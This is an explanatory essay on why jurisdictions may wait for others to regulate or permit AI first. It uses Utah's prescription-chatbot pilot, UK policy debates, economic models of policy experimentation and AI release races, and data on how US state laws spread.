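# Second-mover incentives and free-riding in how jurisdictions regulate frontier AI

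## Why a jurisdiction might let others go first with AI

A second-mover incentive is a reason for a jurisdiction (a state, a country or a bloc such as the European Union that makes its own rules) to let another regulate a new technology first, then decide what to do after seeing the results. It matters for artificial intelligence, and above all for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), because governments have to make decisions about systems whose risks nobody has yet measured well. If most governments wait, few may be left to measure those risks, and governments that fear losing business to rivals may allow systems to be released too soon.

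Utah and Idaho show the choice between going first and waiting on a small scale. On 6 January 2026 Utah announced that Doctronic's AI chatbot could renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. No other state had approved such a programme, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). A patient confirms their identity on a website and answers questions about their medical history. The software checks a national pharmacy database, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor. Human doctors review every order during the initial phase, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

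In neighboring Idaho, legislators introduced a bill on AI medical services that March. The official history of the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 945* (2026) ends with its referral to a committee, and the session closed without its passage. Whether or not anyone in Idaho planned it, the state can now watch what happens to Utah's patients before it decides.

Utah is the first mover here, and Idaho could become a second mover, a jurisdiction that acts after seeing the result. What Idaho learns from Utah's experience is an information spillover. Idaho is free-riding if it uses that knowledge without sharing the cost or risk of producing it. The term isn't a criticism here, since Utah has promised to publish its findings for other governments to use. Doctronic's chatbot is a narrow medical product, not a frontier model, but governments face the same kind of decision about both.

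### Permitting first and regulating first

A jurisdiction can go first by permitting a technology or by regulating it. Utah went first in permitting, which exposed its own patients to any mistakes. The European Union regulated before most others with its AI Act, and so risked adopting a rule that burdens useful products, misses the real dangers or drives companies away. Other jurisdictions can watch both to learn whether the chatbot is safe and whether the law works.

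The effect of waiting depends on existing law. American law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so a state that does nothing keeps prescribing chatbots out. Most general-purpose chatbots need no such permission, so a government that delays regulating them becomes an early permitter by default, with a population that already uses them and is exposed to any risks.

The best-known defence of letting one state go first is Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in a 1932 US Supreme Court case. The Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let the state refuse a licence to a new ice company where existing plants met the need. Brandeis wrote that one brave state could, with its citizens' consent, "serve as a laboratory" for new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Conversable Economist's *States as the Laboratories of Democracy* (2015) points out the irony that such a famous defence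 of state experiments comes from the losing side. Oklahoma's experiment was a restriction, and its main costs, such as dearer ice, would have fallen on Oklahomans. But when a state permits a technology, the harm can spread to other states, and the experiment is then no longer without risk to the rest of the country.

Some writers also use "second mover" to describe a strategy for technology rather than regulation. In *The smart second mover*, Saa-Requejo and a co-author advise Europe to leave the costly building of AI models to others and excel at applying them. They would repeal parts of the AI Act and let companies experiment freely, which would make Europe an early mover in permitting AI experimentation.

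### Early deployment and early testing

Early deployment is real use of an AI system before its risks are well known. Other governments learn nothing from that use alone. Early testing is a trial or an early deployment in which someone measures the results and others can use them. The world can therefore have too much early deployment and too little early testing at the same time.

Utah is letting Doctronic operate in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a company tests a product for a limited time, often with some rules relaxed. The Utah Department of Commerce says the 12-month trial should yield data before the state permanently changes its law. Officials are tracking how promptly patients get refills and whether they keep taking their medicine, along with safety, satisfaction and cost.

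The value of this test is disputed. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, says Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. By July the state had released some initial figures, but the only publication on the technology, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, was a paper by Doctronic's own scientists. They reviewed records from 500 telehealth consultations and found that the software's diagnoses matched those of human doctors 80% of the time. Because the study was about diagnosis, a neighbouring state can learn little from it about refills of blood thinners, which are on Doctronic's list.

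In *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, the law professors Wiseman and Owen (2018) offer a more general standard. They say a policy experiment has a hypothesis, a policy difference that tests it, some control of other influences, data and analysis, a written account, and repetition. They do not insist on laboratory rigour, and they accept what they call "tin-standard" experiments. Utah has a hypothesis and a list of measurements, but its announcement named no comparison group. A count of side effects is hard to interpret without knowing how often similar patients have them when doctors handle the refills.

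### What waiting gains and what it costs

The most obvious benefit of waiting is that a jurisdiction's own residents avoid any harm. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) told the state that it had learned of the pilot only after the launch. Its members warned that patients who renew without reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years, and asked for an immediate suspension. Utah kept the pilot running, and in May Medical Economics (2026) reported that initial results suggested it was working. If the board is right, Idaho's patients have avoided the harm, and if it is wrong, Idaho can learn that without having taken the risk.

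A follower may also avoid a political fight. "Whoever goes first is going to take the slings and arrows," said Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI medical services. He meant opposition from doctors and other health workers who fear for their livelihoods.

A jurisdiction that waits can also copy legal text that another has already tried. Permissions are hard to write largely because few people can get details right in advance, such as which drugs to exclude. Utah has already removed several drugs from Doctronic's list, including one for irregular heartbeats. A state that copies the revised list gets the correction without having to work it out itself.

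But waiting also delays the benefits of AI. Utah's officials argue that slow prescription renewals cause patients to miss their medicine, and that provider shortages leave up to 500,000 residents without adequate mental health care. If AI systems relieve such problems, each year of waiting leaves some people in worse health, though this harm is less visible than that of a bad prescription.

A jurisdiction that waits may also lose investment. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October four companies had pilots in Utah and two large health systems had signed on. This loss is easy to overrate when the product is software. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that Doctronic was already in talks to enter Arizona and Wyoming, which suggests that a latecomer can still get the service even if the company's offices are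 elsewhere.

British MPs worried that the UK would lose influence over standards if it moved late. In August 2023 the House of Commons science committee urged early legislation because other jurisdictions' frameworks "may become the default even if they are less effective", TechRound reported. Research Live's *UK must regulate AI or risk falling behind, MPs say* summarised the concern that a different approach could take hold and be hard to depart from. A June 2024 guest article in UKTN, *The UK has a late-mover advantage in AI regulation*, argued the opposite. It compared the EU to the hare, rushing into detailed rules on something it did not understand, and Britain to the tortoise, which would do better in the long run. Britain has so far provided little evidence for that prediction.

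In a June 2026 debate reported in Westminster Brief's *AI Regulation Bill*, Lord Holmes attacked the government's "wait and see" approach to AI regulation. He said AI systems were already rejecting young job applicants, who often did not know that software had made the decision and had little redress. Baroness Alexander said that Britain feared impeding growth and pointed to Europe as a warning; the week before, the former prime minister Rishi Sunak had advised caution about moving first. The King's Speech had mentioned no AI regulation bill. In July, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister cited a "regulation for growth" bill and the work of the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body. Waiting did not protect the job applicants Lord Holmes described, and a late mover gains its advantage only if it eventually regulates.

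### Free-riding and the option value of waiting

Waiting can benefit a government even when there are no others to free-ride on, so long as information arrives from another source, such as laboratory research. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) makes this point using the finance concept of a "real option". A company that can invest but doesn't have to holds a real option, and when the future is uncertain, the right to decide later has value. Regulators hold the same kind of option over a law. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, concludes that not passing AI bills has value.

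An example with invented numbers shows how that value arises and where free-riding occurs. Suppose a government thinks a system is equally likely to be good or bad. A good system will bring benefits worth 100, 10 of it in the first year. A bad one will do harm worth 12 in the first year, and 80 in total unless someone stops it.

- If nobody can withdraw a permission, permitting now is worth (100 − 80) / 2 = 10.
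- If research will settle the question within a year, waiting is worth (100 − 10) / 2 = 45, because the government then permits only a good system and loses only the first year's benefit.

The difference of 35 is the option value of waiting, and it needs no neighbour.

Now suppose that the government can withdraw permission after a year, and that only real use will reveal whether the system is good. Permitting now is worth (100 − 12) / 2 = 44. A government on its own would go ahead, because a year of waiting would teach it nothing. If a neighbour permits the system first, though, the government can watch the results, and waiting is worth 45. That is 1 more than permitting now, and the neighbour's population bears the risk of the trial. Two such governments would each prefer the other to go first, and if both wait, neither learns anything. Economists have modelled this stand-off formally.

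Most of the gain from waiting in the example comes from irreversibility, which is an argument for permissions that expire, like Utah's. But permissions that look temporary can still grow. Mello, commenting for Stanford Law School, warned of "scope creep", in which officials approve one use of AI and soon have far more of it than they planned. In October, Utah opened a path for AI to write first-time acne prescriptions, with doctors reviewing every case, according to WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026).

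Irreversibility also limits Rinehart's argument for holding the option to regulate in reserve, because the technology stays in use while legislators wait. The argument supports waiting if a bad law would be hard to undo, but it supports acting early if the harm would be. Rinehart replies that governments already have consumer protection law, powers to recall products and more than 500 AI-relevant federal regulations, standards and other documents. These address ordinary defects better than damage that no recall can repair.

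### Whether states experiment enough

If states benefit from free-riding, they may do little of the policy experimentation that Brandeis described. Wiseman and Owen argue that a state often does best to adopt a policy after another state has shown that it works and fixed its problems. Copying a policy is easier than inventing one, and politicians who try something new risk losing votes. They cite Brian Galle and Joseph Leahy, who concluded in 2009 that state and local governments, left to themselves, innovate far less than would be best for society. Wiseman and Owen propose a larger federal role. The US Department of Agriculture, for instance, built research stations around the country to test ways of saving topsoil.

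Wiseman and Owen concede that there are also incentives to go first, since a leader can become known as a policy pioneer and voters sometimes reward a state for being different. Utah seems to be an example. Its officials advertise the state as first in the nation, and the head of its AI office told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that companies should be able to proceed "without waiting years and years for the government to figure itself out". Rivalry can also lead to a race to the bottom, in which jurisdictions weaken their rules, or companies release systems too early, because they fear losing out to others. Nobody can count the experiments that states never ran, so the scholars' doubts about state laboratories rest on case studies and on incentives, which can encourage experiments as well as discourage them.

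### Four conditions

Four conditions determine whether a jurisdiction benefits from waiting and whether waiting leaves the world with too few tests: harm stays local, others can see the results, the results apply elsewhere, and the jurisdiction that waited acts on them. These conditions apply to medicines and driverless cars as much as to chatbots.

Some uses of AI endanger only people in the jurisdiction that permits them. A wrong prescription refill in Salt Lake City, for example, hurts a patient in Utah. But harm from a frontier model can cross borders, because a hacker in a country that permits the model can use it to attack a hospital in a country that does not. Waiting does not protect a jurisdiction from this kind of harm. The first mover also has less reason to be careful when outsiders bear part of the harm, so too much early deployment becomes the more likely problem.

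A jurisdiction that waits can see how AI worked elsewhere only if somebody measures the results and publishes enough for an outsider to judge. It can free-ride only on early testing, because early deployment that nobody measures produces anecdotes and the occasional scandal. Companies also have little reason to volunteer disappointing figures.

Even good data from one jurisdiction may not apply in another. Wiseman and Owen compare the American states to a laboratory with fifty different animals, no two the same, which no medical researcher would choose. They add that when two policies differ in four or five ways at once, it is hard to tell which difference mattered. Comparing countries is harder still, because the US, China and the EU regulate AI in sharply different ways, as Euronews reported in *Laws, pledges or an iron grip?* (2026). Companies also keep replacing their AI models, so a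 result for last year's version may not hold for this year's. Where results do not transfer, governments cannot free-ride on them and must run their own tests or go without the evidence.

Finally, the observer has to act on what it sees. The most formal way is reliance, in which a regulator uses another regulator's assessment in place of its own full review. Looser copying is also common, and HIT Consultant (2026) expected states to replicate Utah's pilot rapidly if it went well. But policy diffusion, the spread of a policy from one jurisdiction to others for whatever reason, does not prove that the later ones learned from the first. Idaho's *House Bill 945* (Miller, 2026) would have set up a licensing framework and an 11-member board. It would have created an "AI Medical Services Act", the same name as the Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), which dates from the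 month of Utah's launch. Legislators introduced the Idaho bill eleven weeks after Utah's announcement, too early for many results, so if it had passed, Idaho would have followed Utah without waiting for the evidence.

Britain runs the opposite risk, of waiting indefinitely. In 2024 the Commons science committee recommended that the government report every quarter on whether its criteria for legislating had been met, as Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* recounts. Published criteria of this kind let outsiders tell whether a government is waiting for evidence or merely putting off a decision.

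## Two models: when governments wait too long and when they rush

In *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, Callander and Harstad (2015) modeled when governments that can learn from each other will hold back from testing policies, and how free-riding changes the tests they still run. Rivals can also push each other into acting too soon. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) modeled firms deciding when to release an AI system, and found that competition can make them release it too early or too late.

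### A test that two governments can use

The model, which Callander and Harstad (2013) first circulated as a working paper, has two "districts" that can be states in a federation or independent countries. Each chooses a policy and decides whether to test it. A test costs k and succeeds with probability p, and success raises the policy's value by 1. Both districts then see both results, and each either keeps its own policy or adopts the other's. For a trial of an AI system, k would include staff, data collection and the harm the government expects its own residents to suffer.

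The simplest case is a pair of identical districts that benefit as much from a neighbour's success as from their own. A district with no neighbour tests if p exceeds k. If its neighbour is already testing, its own test makes a difference only when it succeeds and the neighbour's fails. This happens with probability p(1 − p), so the district tests only if p(1 − p) exceeds k. The neighbour would also gain in that case, because it could drop its failed policy and copy the successful one. A second test is therefore worth 2p(1 − p) to the pair. When k lies between p(1 − p) and 2p(1 − p), a second test would make the pair better off, but neither district will run it.

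Suppose that p is 0.6 and k is 0.3. If only one district tests, it expects to net 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, while its neighbour copies any success without testing and expects 0.6, for a total of 0.9. If both test, the chance of at least one success rises to 0.84, and each expects to net 0.54, for a total of 1.08. The second test therefore adds 0.18 to the total, but the free-rider would lose 0.06 by running it.

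| | Neighbour tests | Neighbour waits |
|---|---|---|
| **District tests** | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| **District waits** | 0.60 | 0 |

A district that is sure its neighbour will wait does better to test, so free-riding is likely to result in one test where two would be best. The risk of no test comes from uncertainty. If the districts choose at the same time and neither knows what the other will do, there is an equilibrium in which each tests with probability 5/6, and one time in 36 neither does. Governments that can keep putting off the choice may go longer without a test, but Callander and Harstad's model gives each district only one chance to choose.

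### Making a test less useful to the neighbours

The model's most surprising results come from letting the districts want different things, as real governments do. Suppose each district has an ideal policy and loses more from any other policy the further it lies from that ideal. If the districts are not too far apart, the pair does best when both test policies closer to the middle, so that a district whose test fails can copy the other with little loss. If the loss rises with the square of the distance and p is 0.6, each should move 24% of the way towards the other's ideal.

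Callander and Harstad found that self-interested districts do the reverse. A district can discourage free-riding by testing a policy that its neighbour would dislike copying. With p at 0.6 and k at 0.3, both districts test only if each finds the other's policy worse than its own by at least a sixth of the value of a success. If their tastes already differ by that much, each tests its ideal policy. If their tastes are closer, each shifts its policy past its own ideal, away from its neighbour's, until the neighbour finds it worthwhile to test. If their tastes are nearly identical, the shift needed is too large to be worthwhile, so one district tests its ideal policy and the other free-rides.

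A government could do something similar with AI by building a trial around a national records system that no neighbour has. It would be hard to prove that the government did this to prevent copying, since it would also have ordinary reasons to use its own system. Callander's explanation to Andrews (2015), who wrote about the paper for Stanford's business school, doesn't depend on a wish to prevent copying. Without a federation to bind the states together, he said, "I choose a policy that fits me perfectly", whether or not it suits anyone else.

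Some disagreement is therefore useful. If tastes differ just enough for both districts to test their ideal policies, each nets 0.5 in the example, for a total of 1.0. Identical districts net a total of only 0.9, because one doesn't test. So free-riding should be worst among governments that resemble each other, which also have the most to learn from each other.

A central government can change these incentives even if it is, in Callander's word, "clumsy". Suppose it leaves the districts alone while they test and then imposes a single policy on both. It chooses a successful policy over a failed one, and otherwise chooses whichever is closer to what the median voter wants. This is wasteful once the tests are done, since a district may have to give up a policy that works. But the prospect of harmonisation turns testing into a tournament, in which a district that sits out may have to adopt its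 neighbour's policy even if that policy failed. Callander gives the example of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, which made elements of an earlier Massachusetts scheme national.

The tournament helps only when tests are more likely to fail than to succeed. In a numerical example of Callander and Harstad's, p is 1/3 and k is 1/4, and harmonisation lowers the difference in tastes needed for both districts to test from a quarter of the value of a success to a sixth. When p is above 1/2, a district that succeeds will often face a neighbour that has also succeeded, and may lose its policy anyway. With p at 0.6 and k at 0.3, harmonisation raises the required difference from a sixth to a fifth. Harmonisation can beat decentralisation only if p is below 1 divided by the number of districts, so the condition gets stricter as that number grows. For the 27 members of the EU,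 that would mean tests with less than a 4% chance of success. Harmonised rules may have other merits, but in this model they are a poor way to encourage many governments to test policies that will probably work.

Payment is a more direct remedy. If a district had to pay the tester 0.1 for each success it copied, it would get 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 from free-riding, the same as from testing, so a small fee would be enough to make the second test happen. But the fee would be hard to collect, because a government that can read another's published results has little reason to pay for them.

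Secrecy also strengthens the incentive to test, which is an argument against publishing results. If secrecy limited a copier to five-sixths of the value of a neighbour's success, both districts would be willing to test, and their combined payoff would be 1.0 instead of 0.9. The argument is weaker for safety findings than for policy designs, because a government that conceals a dangerous flaw in an AI system may protect its incentive to run tests but leaves everyone else exposed to the flaw.

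### Elections, numbers and the choice of experiment

Callander and Harstad credit Rose-Ackerman's *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980) with the first formal analysis of experiments in federal systems. She asked whether politicians seeking re-election will try new policies, and showed how free-riding weakens their incentive to do so. According to Strumpf's *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (2002), voters in her model reward politicians for doing better than their neighbours, but the politicians do not respond to one another's choices.

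Some evidence suggests that elections affect how much politicians experiment with policy. In *The Role of Electoral Incentives for Policy Innovation*, Bernecker, Boyer and Gathmann studied US governors in the years around the 1996 welfare reform. Governors who could not run again experimented more than those seeking re-election. However, governors with strong electoral support experimented less than those with little, so job security alone doesn't explain who takes risks.

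Strumpf added governments' strategic responses to each other. In his model, two regions choose between a policy whose results they know and an experimental one, and each can learn from the other's experience. The more similar their results are likely to be, the stronger the temptation to wait. Free-riding also increases with the number of governments. But he found an exception when several experiments are available, as with AI, which has many uses to try. A government then learns more by trying a different experiment from its neighbour's than by repeating the same one, so free-riding can lead governments to divide the experiments among themselves.

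*Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (Cai and Treisman, 2007; journal version 2009) compares local governments with a central one that can run different trials in different places. In its model, local governments test too little, and a central government often tests too much because a national candidate needs to please only a majority and can use the remaining districts for experiments. If local governments each decide independently and at random whether to test, then as their number grows, the chance that a given government tests falls towards zero, while the expected number of tests settles at a constant. By that logic, a world with 200 governments would produce hardly more tests than a world with 50.

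### When a failed test harms the neighbour

In all of these calculations, the tester bears the loss from failure. Callander and Harstad include no damage to the neighbour. The arithmetic below adds some to the example with p at 0.6 and k at 0.3, but this is not one of their results.

Suppose each failed test does harm s to the neighbour. A test fails with probability 0.4, so its expected harm is 0.4s. The second test was worth 0.18 to the pair, so one test is better than two once s exceeds 0.45. The first test was worth 0.9 to the pair, so they would be better off with no test once s exceeds 2.25. The tester, however, still nets 0.3 and has no reason to stop.

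Between those two values is a range in which a test benefits the pair but harms the neighbour. The neighbour expects to gain 0.6 from copying and lose 0.4s from failures, so it would rather have no test once s exceeds 1.5. If s is 2, a single test still gains the pair 0.1, but the neighbour loses 0.2. The tester could pay the neighbour 0.2 and still gain 0.1. Without such a payment, "free-riding" is a poor description of the neighbour's position, because the risk it bears from the tester's experiment outweighs what it gains by copying.

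Cai and Treisman had already found that harm to neighbours has no effect on a local government's choice. In their example, three districts consider relaxing pollution controls, and each district that does so sends smog into the other two. Decentralised districts run the same number of experiments however large that damage is, because none of them takes the damage to the others into account. Evidence on frontier models is needed to determine whether AI does damage across borders on this scale.

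So far, the two tests have had independent outcomes, as if the governments were trying out unrelated systems. If both deploy the same AI model for the same purpose, they will tend to succeed or fail together. When the outcomes are perfectly correlated, a second test repeats the burden of the first without adding information. With no harm to neighbours, the two governments together would get 0.6 from two tests and 0.9 from one. Free-riding is then efficient, though the government that runs the test may think it unfair.

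The second test stops being worth its cost well before the two outcomes are perfectly correlated. If ρ is the correlation between them, the chance that one test succeeds where the other fails is multiplied by 1 − ρ. In the example, the second test is worth 0.48(1 − ρ), which drops below its cost of 0.3 when ρ passes 0.375. That gives governments a reason to vary their trials, such as by putting the same model to a different use or measuring something the other government left out. Perfect correlation also doesn't guarantee that anyone will run the first test. If the cost k were 0.8, one test would still leave the pair 0.4 better off, but neither district would run it because the tester would be 0.2 worse off.

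### Learning from time and learning from use

Whether delay leaves the world knowing less depends on how people find out about harm. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy in which many sectors can adopt a powerful new technology that may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to return to their old technology. They assumed that people learn about the danger as time passes, however many sectors use the technology. In their model, each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely.

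On that assumption, it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and usually faster later, once society is fairly sure no disaster is coming. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power, then after a certain point faster progress is a reason to adopt more slowly. Firms adopt too fast if they do not bear all the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ between sectors or, where these are impractical, a ban in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

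Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changed the assumption about learning and reached a different conclusion. In his model, harm is discovered only through use, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose a technology brings benefits of 1 in each of two periods, may also do harm of 3 in each, and both periods count equally. A government that considered only the first period would permit the technology if the probability of harm were below one third. But if use reveals whether the technology is harmful and the government can reverse its decision, permission is worthwhile up to a probability of one half, because the government can stop after a bad first period. If it cannot reverse the decision, partial adoption may be best, since it can reveal harm while limiting the damage.

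The two papers are compatible. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, argues that the case for a pause depends on what can be learned during it. Researchers can test for some dangers in a laboratory, such as a model giving instructions for making a weapon, and a government can wait for those results. Other harms, such as the effects of years of chatbot use on schoolchildren, may show up only in use, so governments would learn little about them during a pause.

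### When firms compete to release first

Nothing in Callander and Harstad's model rewards a district for being early. Choi and colleagues add such a reward. Their model has two periods. A firm can release its AI system in the first, or test it internally and decide in the second. Release shows by the end of the first period whether the system is safe, and the firm can then withdraw an unsafe one without doing further harm. These are the variables:

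- λ is the probability that the system is unsafe.
- A safe system earns the firm a profit of 1 per period and gives consumers a benefit of C.
- An unsafe system does harm of D to society, of which the firm has to pay L.
- δ is the weight of the second period relative to the first.
- β is the probability that internal testing detects an unsafe system. A safe system always passes.
- ρ is the correlation between the safety of the two firms' systems.
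- m is the market share that an early firm keeps when its rival enters later, and is more than half. (Choi and colleagues call it k, which here already stands for the cost of a test.)

A single firm with only one period and no testing would release its system if λ were below 1/(1 + L). With two periods, there are three thresholds:

- Early release is profitable if λ is below (1 + δ)/(1 + δ + L).
- Testing first is profitable if λ is below 1/(1 + (1 − β)L).
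- If both are profitable, the firm prefers early release when λ is below 1/(1 + [1 − δ(1 − β)]L).

In an example where L is 3 and δ is 1, a firm whose internal testing catches 80% of unsafe systems releases at once when λ is below 0.29. Between 0.29 and 0.63 it tests first and releases only if the test finds nothing, and above 0.63 it never releases. If testing catches only 40%, the firm ignores the test, releasing at once when λ is below 0.40 and otherwise never. So with a 35% chance that its system is unsafe, a firm with a good test tests first, while a firm with a poor one releases at once and learns from public use whether the system is unsafe. In this example, testing becomes worth using once it catches more than half of unsafe systems.

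Society's thresholds have the same form, with 1 + C in place of the firm's profit and D in place of L. The firm's choice matches society's if D/L equals 1 + C, so if C is 1 and L is 3, D must be 6. If D is 30 instead, even with the 80% test society would want immediate release only when λ is below 0.08, and no release at all when λ is above 0.25. With liability this low, a firm is too eager to release even without a competitor.

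Competition adds two distortions, which the two examples in the table illustrate. The entries are each firm's expected profit, calculated from Choi and colleagues' formulas. In both examples, λ is 0.55, L and δ are 1, and the two systems are perfectly correlated, so either both are safe or neither is. In the first row, internal testing is perfect and an early firm keeps 80% of the market. In the second, testing catches 85% of unsafe systems and an early firm keeps 52%.

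| | Both release early | Both wait | Release early alone | Wait while the rival releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Perfect test, large head start** | 0.175 | 0.225 | 0.260 | 0.090 |
| **Imperfect test, small head start** | 0.175 | 0.149 | 0.134 | 0.216 |

With a large head start, the firms would do best if both waited, since they would learn as much from a perfect test as from release. But each firm earns more by releasing, whether the other waits (0.260 against 0.225) or releases (0.175 against 0.090). So both release early and earn less than if both had waited, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom.

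When the head start is small and the test is imperfect, early release provides information that the test may miss. The firms would earn more in total if at least one released early, but both wait. A firm that releases first alone earns 0.134, less than the 0.149 it earns if both wait. If its rival releases first, a firm still prefers to wait, because it learns whether its own system is safe without releasing it and loses only a little of the market. The districts in Callander and Harstad's model free-ride in the same way.

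Correlation also makes a race more likely. A firm benefits from a head start only if a rival later competes with it. When the systems are alike, a firm whose system is safe can expect its rival's to be safe too, so the head start is worth more. If the systems in the first row were uncorrelated, a race would no longer be inevitable. Both firms might wait or both might release, depending on what each expected the other to do. Choi and colleagues call the outcome where both release a race driven by the fear of missing out.

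In the general case, with L and δ still at 1, they found that for a given head start, a system only slightly more likely to be unsafe than safe can set off a race. At a higher risk, the problem becomes free-riding, and when λ is above about 0.73, neither firm would release early, whether they competed or cooperated. These ranges come from simple assumptions about profit and are not estimates for real AI systems.

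"Too few" releases here means too few to maximise the firms' joint profit. If the harm to society is very large and the two periods count about equally, society does best when neither firm releases early. Free-riding between firms would then benefit the public, and only the race would need a remedy. Choi and colleagues suggest higher liability, measures that reduce the advantage of being first, and support for more varied AI systems. Where these are not enough, they see a case for regulating risky releases directly.

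### From firms to governments

Much of this applies to governments that decide when to permit an AI system. Harm to a government's own residents replaces the firm's liability, L, and harm abroad replaces the rest of D. The head start becomes whatever lasting benefit a country gets from permitting the system first, such as investment or influence over standards. A government has reason to rush if that benefit is large and it can learn most of what it needs from laboratory tests, and reason to wait if the benefit is small and the danger will become clear only when the system is in use.

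Doctronic's case suggests that the head start may be small for software, and two countries that permit the same system do not divide a fixed market. Governments are therefore less likely than firms to race each other, except when they compete for something only one can have, such as a company's headquarters.

The remedies for firms work less well for governments. A legislature can raise a firm's liability until its incentives match society's, but no court routinely makes a government pay for harm abroad caused by what it permits. Choi and colleagues also assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system completely. A government can end a prescribing trial, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for caution applies better in that case.

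However, governments can pool their test results, which the firms in the model cannot do. Better shared testing would reduce the need for anyone to learn from an early release. In the single-firm example, waiting was worthwhile because the test was good.

The largest difference is that firms release AI systems and governments usually permit them. A government that has permitted a general-purpose chatbot by default is not waiting in either model's sense, even if it does nothing. It can still learn from other countries, but mostly about how to regulate. Both models also assume that observers will copy successes but not failures, which is far from certain with governments.

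## Do governments copy what works? US state laws and Chinese pilot programmes

A government that waits gains from a neighbour's test only if it reads the result correctly. In the earlier example, waiting beat permitting at once by only 45 to 44. Suppose the waiting government draws the right conclusion from its neighbour's trial with probability q, and otherwise rejects a good system (worth 90 after a year's delay) or permits a bad one for a year (a harm of 12). Waiting is then worth (90q − 12(1 − q)) / 2, which exceeds 44 only if q is above 98%. The required accuracy is lower when a bad system would do more harm. If the first-year harm were 60, waiting would be better than permitting at once if q were above two-thirds.

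Nobody has measured q for real governments. But there are long records of which policies American states and Chinese cities adopted and when, and researchers have used them to study whether successful policies were much more likely to spread.

### How laws spread among American states

In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, DellaVigna and Kim (2025) collected the adoption dates of 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020. Most came from a database that political scientists maintain, and 53 came from economists' working papers that evaluated state laws. The policies range from seat belts and smoking bans to abortion, guns and voter registration.

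California ranks highest among the states that go first, and small Connecticut is also near the top, while Texas and Florida are in the middle. States with large populations or high incomes were no more likely to introduce a policy, although more urban states did so more often. If the cost of testing a policy were the main obstacle, we would expect big, rich states to run more tests.

To find out which states follow others, DellaVigna and Kim used a hazard model, which here estimates the chance that a state without a policy adopts it in a given year, once at least one other state has it. For each state, they took the closest third of the other states (15 of 47) and compared the number of adopters in that group with the number expected by chance. The resulting measure runs from −1 to 1. If 16 states have a law and 5 of them are among the 15 closest, about as many as chance would produce, the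 measure is 0.01. If 10 are, it is 0.998.

They calculated this for distance, demographic and economic similarity, the Republican share of recent presidential votes, and party control. For party control, the comparison group is all the states with the same kind of government. The table gives the coefficient on each kind of similarity. The party control column applies to states where one party holds the governorship and both legislative chambers.

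| Decade | Distance | Demographics and economy | Republican vote share | Party control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1950s–60s** | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.28 | −0.19 |
| **1970s** | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| **1980s** | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| **1990s** | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| **2000s** | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| **2010s** | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

A coefficient of 0.64 means that the odds of adoption multiply by 1.9 when the measure goes from 0 to 1. In the 2010s, a state had on average a 5% chance of adopting a given policy in a given year. Strong uptake among governments of the same party would raise that chance to about 9%, and strong uptake among nearby states would raise it from 5% to about 7%.

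DellaVigna and Kim conclude that proximity was the best predictor from the 1950s to the 1990s and that politics has overtaken it since. The claim about proximity fits the period as a whole better than it fits each decade. In the 1980s, distance had a smaller coefficient than demographics or party control, though the margins of error overlap. The evidence for the shift to politics is much stronger, since both political coefficients jumped after 2000 and stayed high.

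A simulation of a law that California introduces in 2000 shows the change. With coefficients from the 1990s, the law spreads through the West and to a few similar states such as Florida. With coefficients from the 2010s, it spreads to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, and nearby Utah and Arizona become less likely to adopt it.

In *Who are your neighbors?*, Mallinson (2021) also found that ideology had become more important and proximity less so. DellaVigna and Kim instead estimate that states still follow their neighbours about as much as they did in the 1970s, and now follow their party as well.

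Utah and Idaho are neighbours, and Republicans controlled both governments when Idaho's legislators introduced their AI medical services bill. Both patterns therefore suggest that Idaho would follow Utah, whether or not the prescribing chatbot turns out to be safe.

### Medicaid and the role of party

Lawmakers who follow their party could still be learning sensibly, if they expect a law that suited similar voters elsewhere to suit their own. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, gives some reason to doubt that explanation.

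States could join the original Medicaid programme from January 1966, with the federal government paying between 50% and 83% of the cost. Twenty-six joined within a year, 37 within two, and nearly all within four. How a state voted had no bearing on when it joined. The Affordable Care Act later offered states money to extend Medicaid to adults earning up to 138% of the poverty line. Its terms were more generous, with the federal government paying the whole cost for newly eligible people at first and 90% later. This time a state's Republican vote share predicted very accurately when it would join, and many Republican states had not joined by 2021.

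The states that stayed out had a larger share of residents who would have benefited, so need does not explain the difference. Their leaders may have had other reasons to refuse, such as opposition to a larger federal role, but those reasons do not depend on how the expansion worked in the states that went first.

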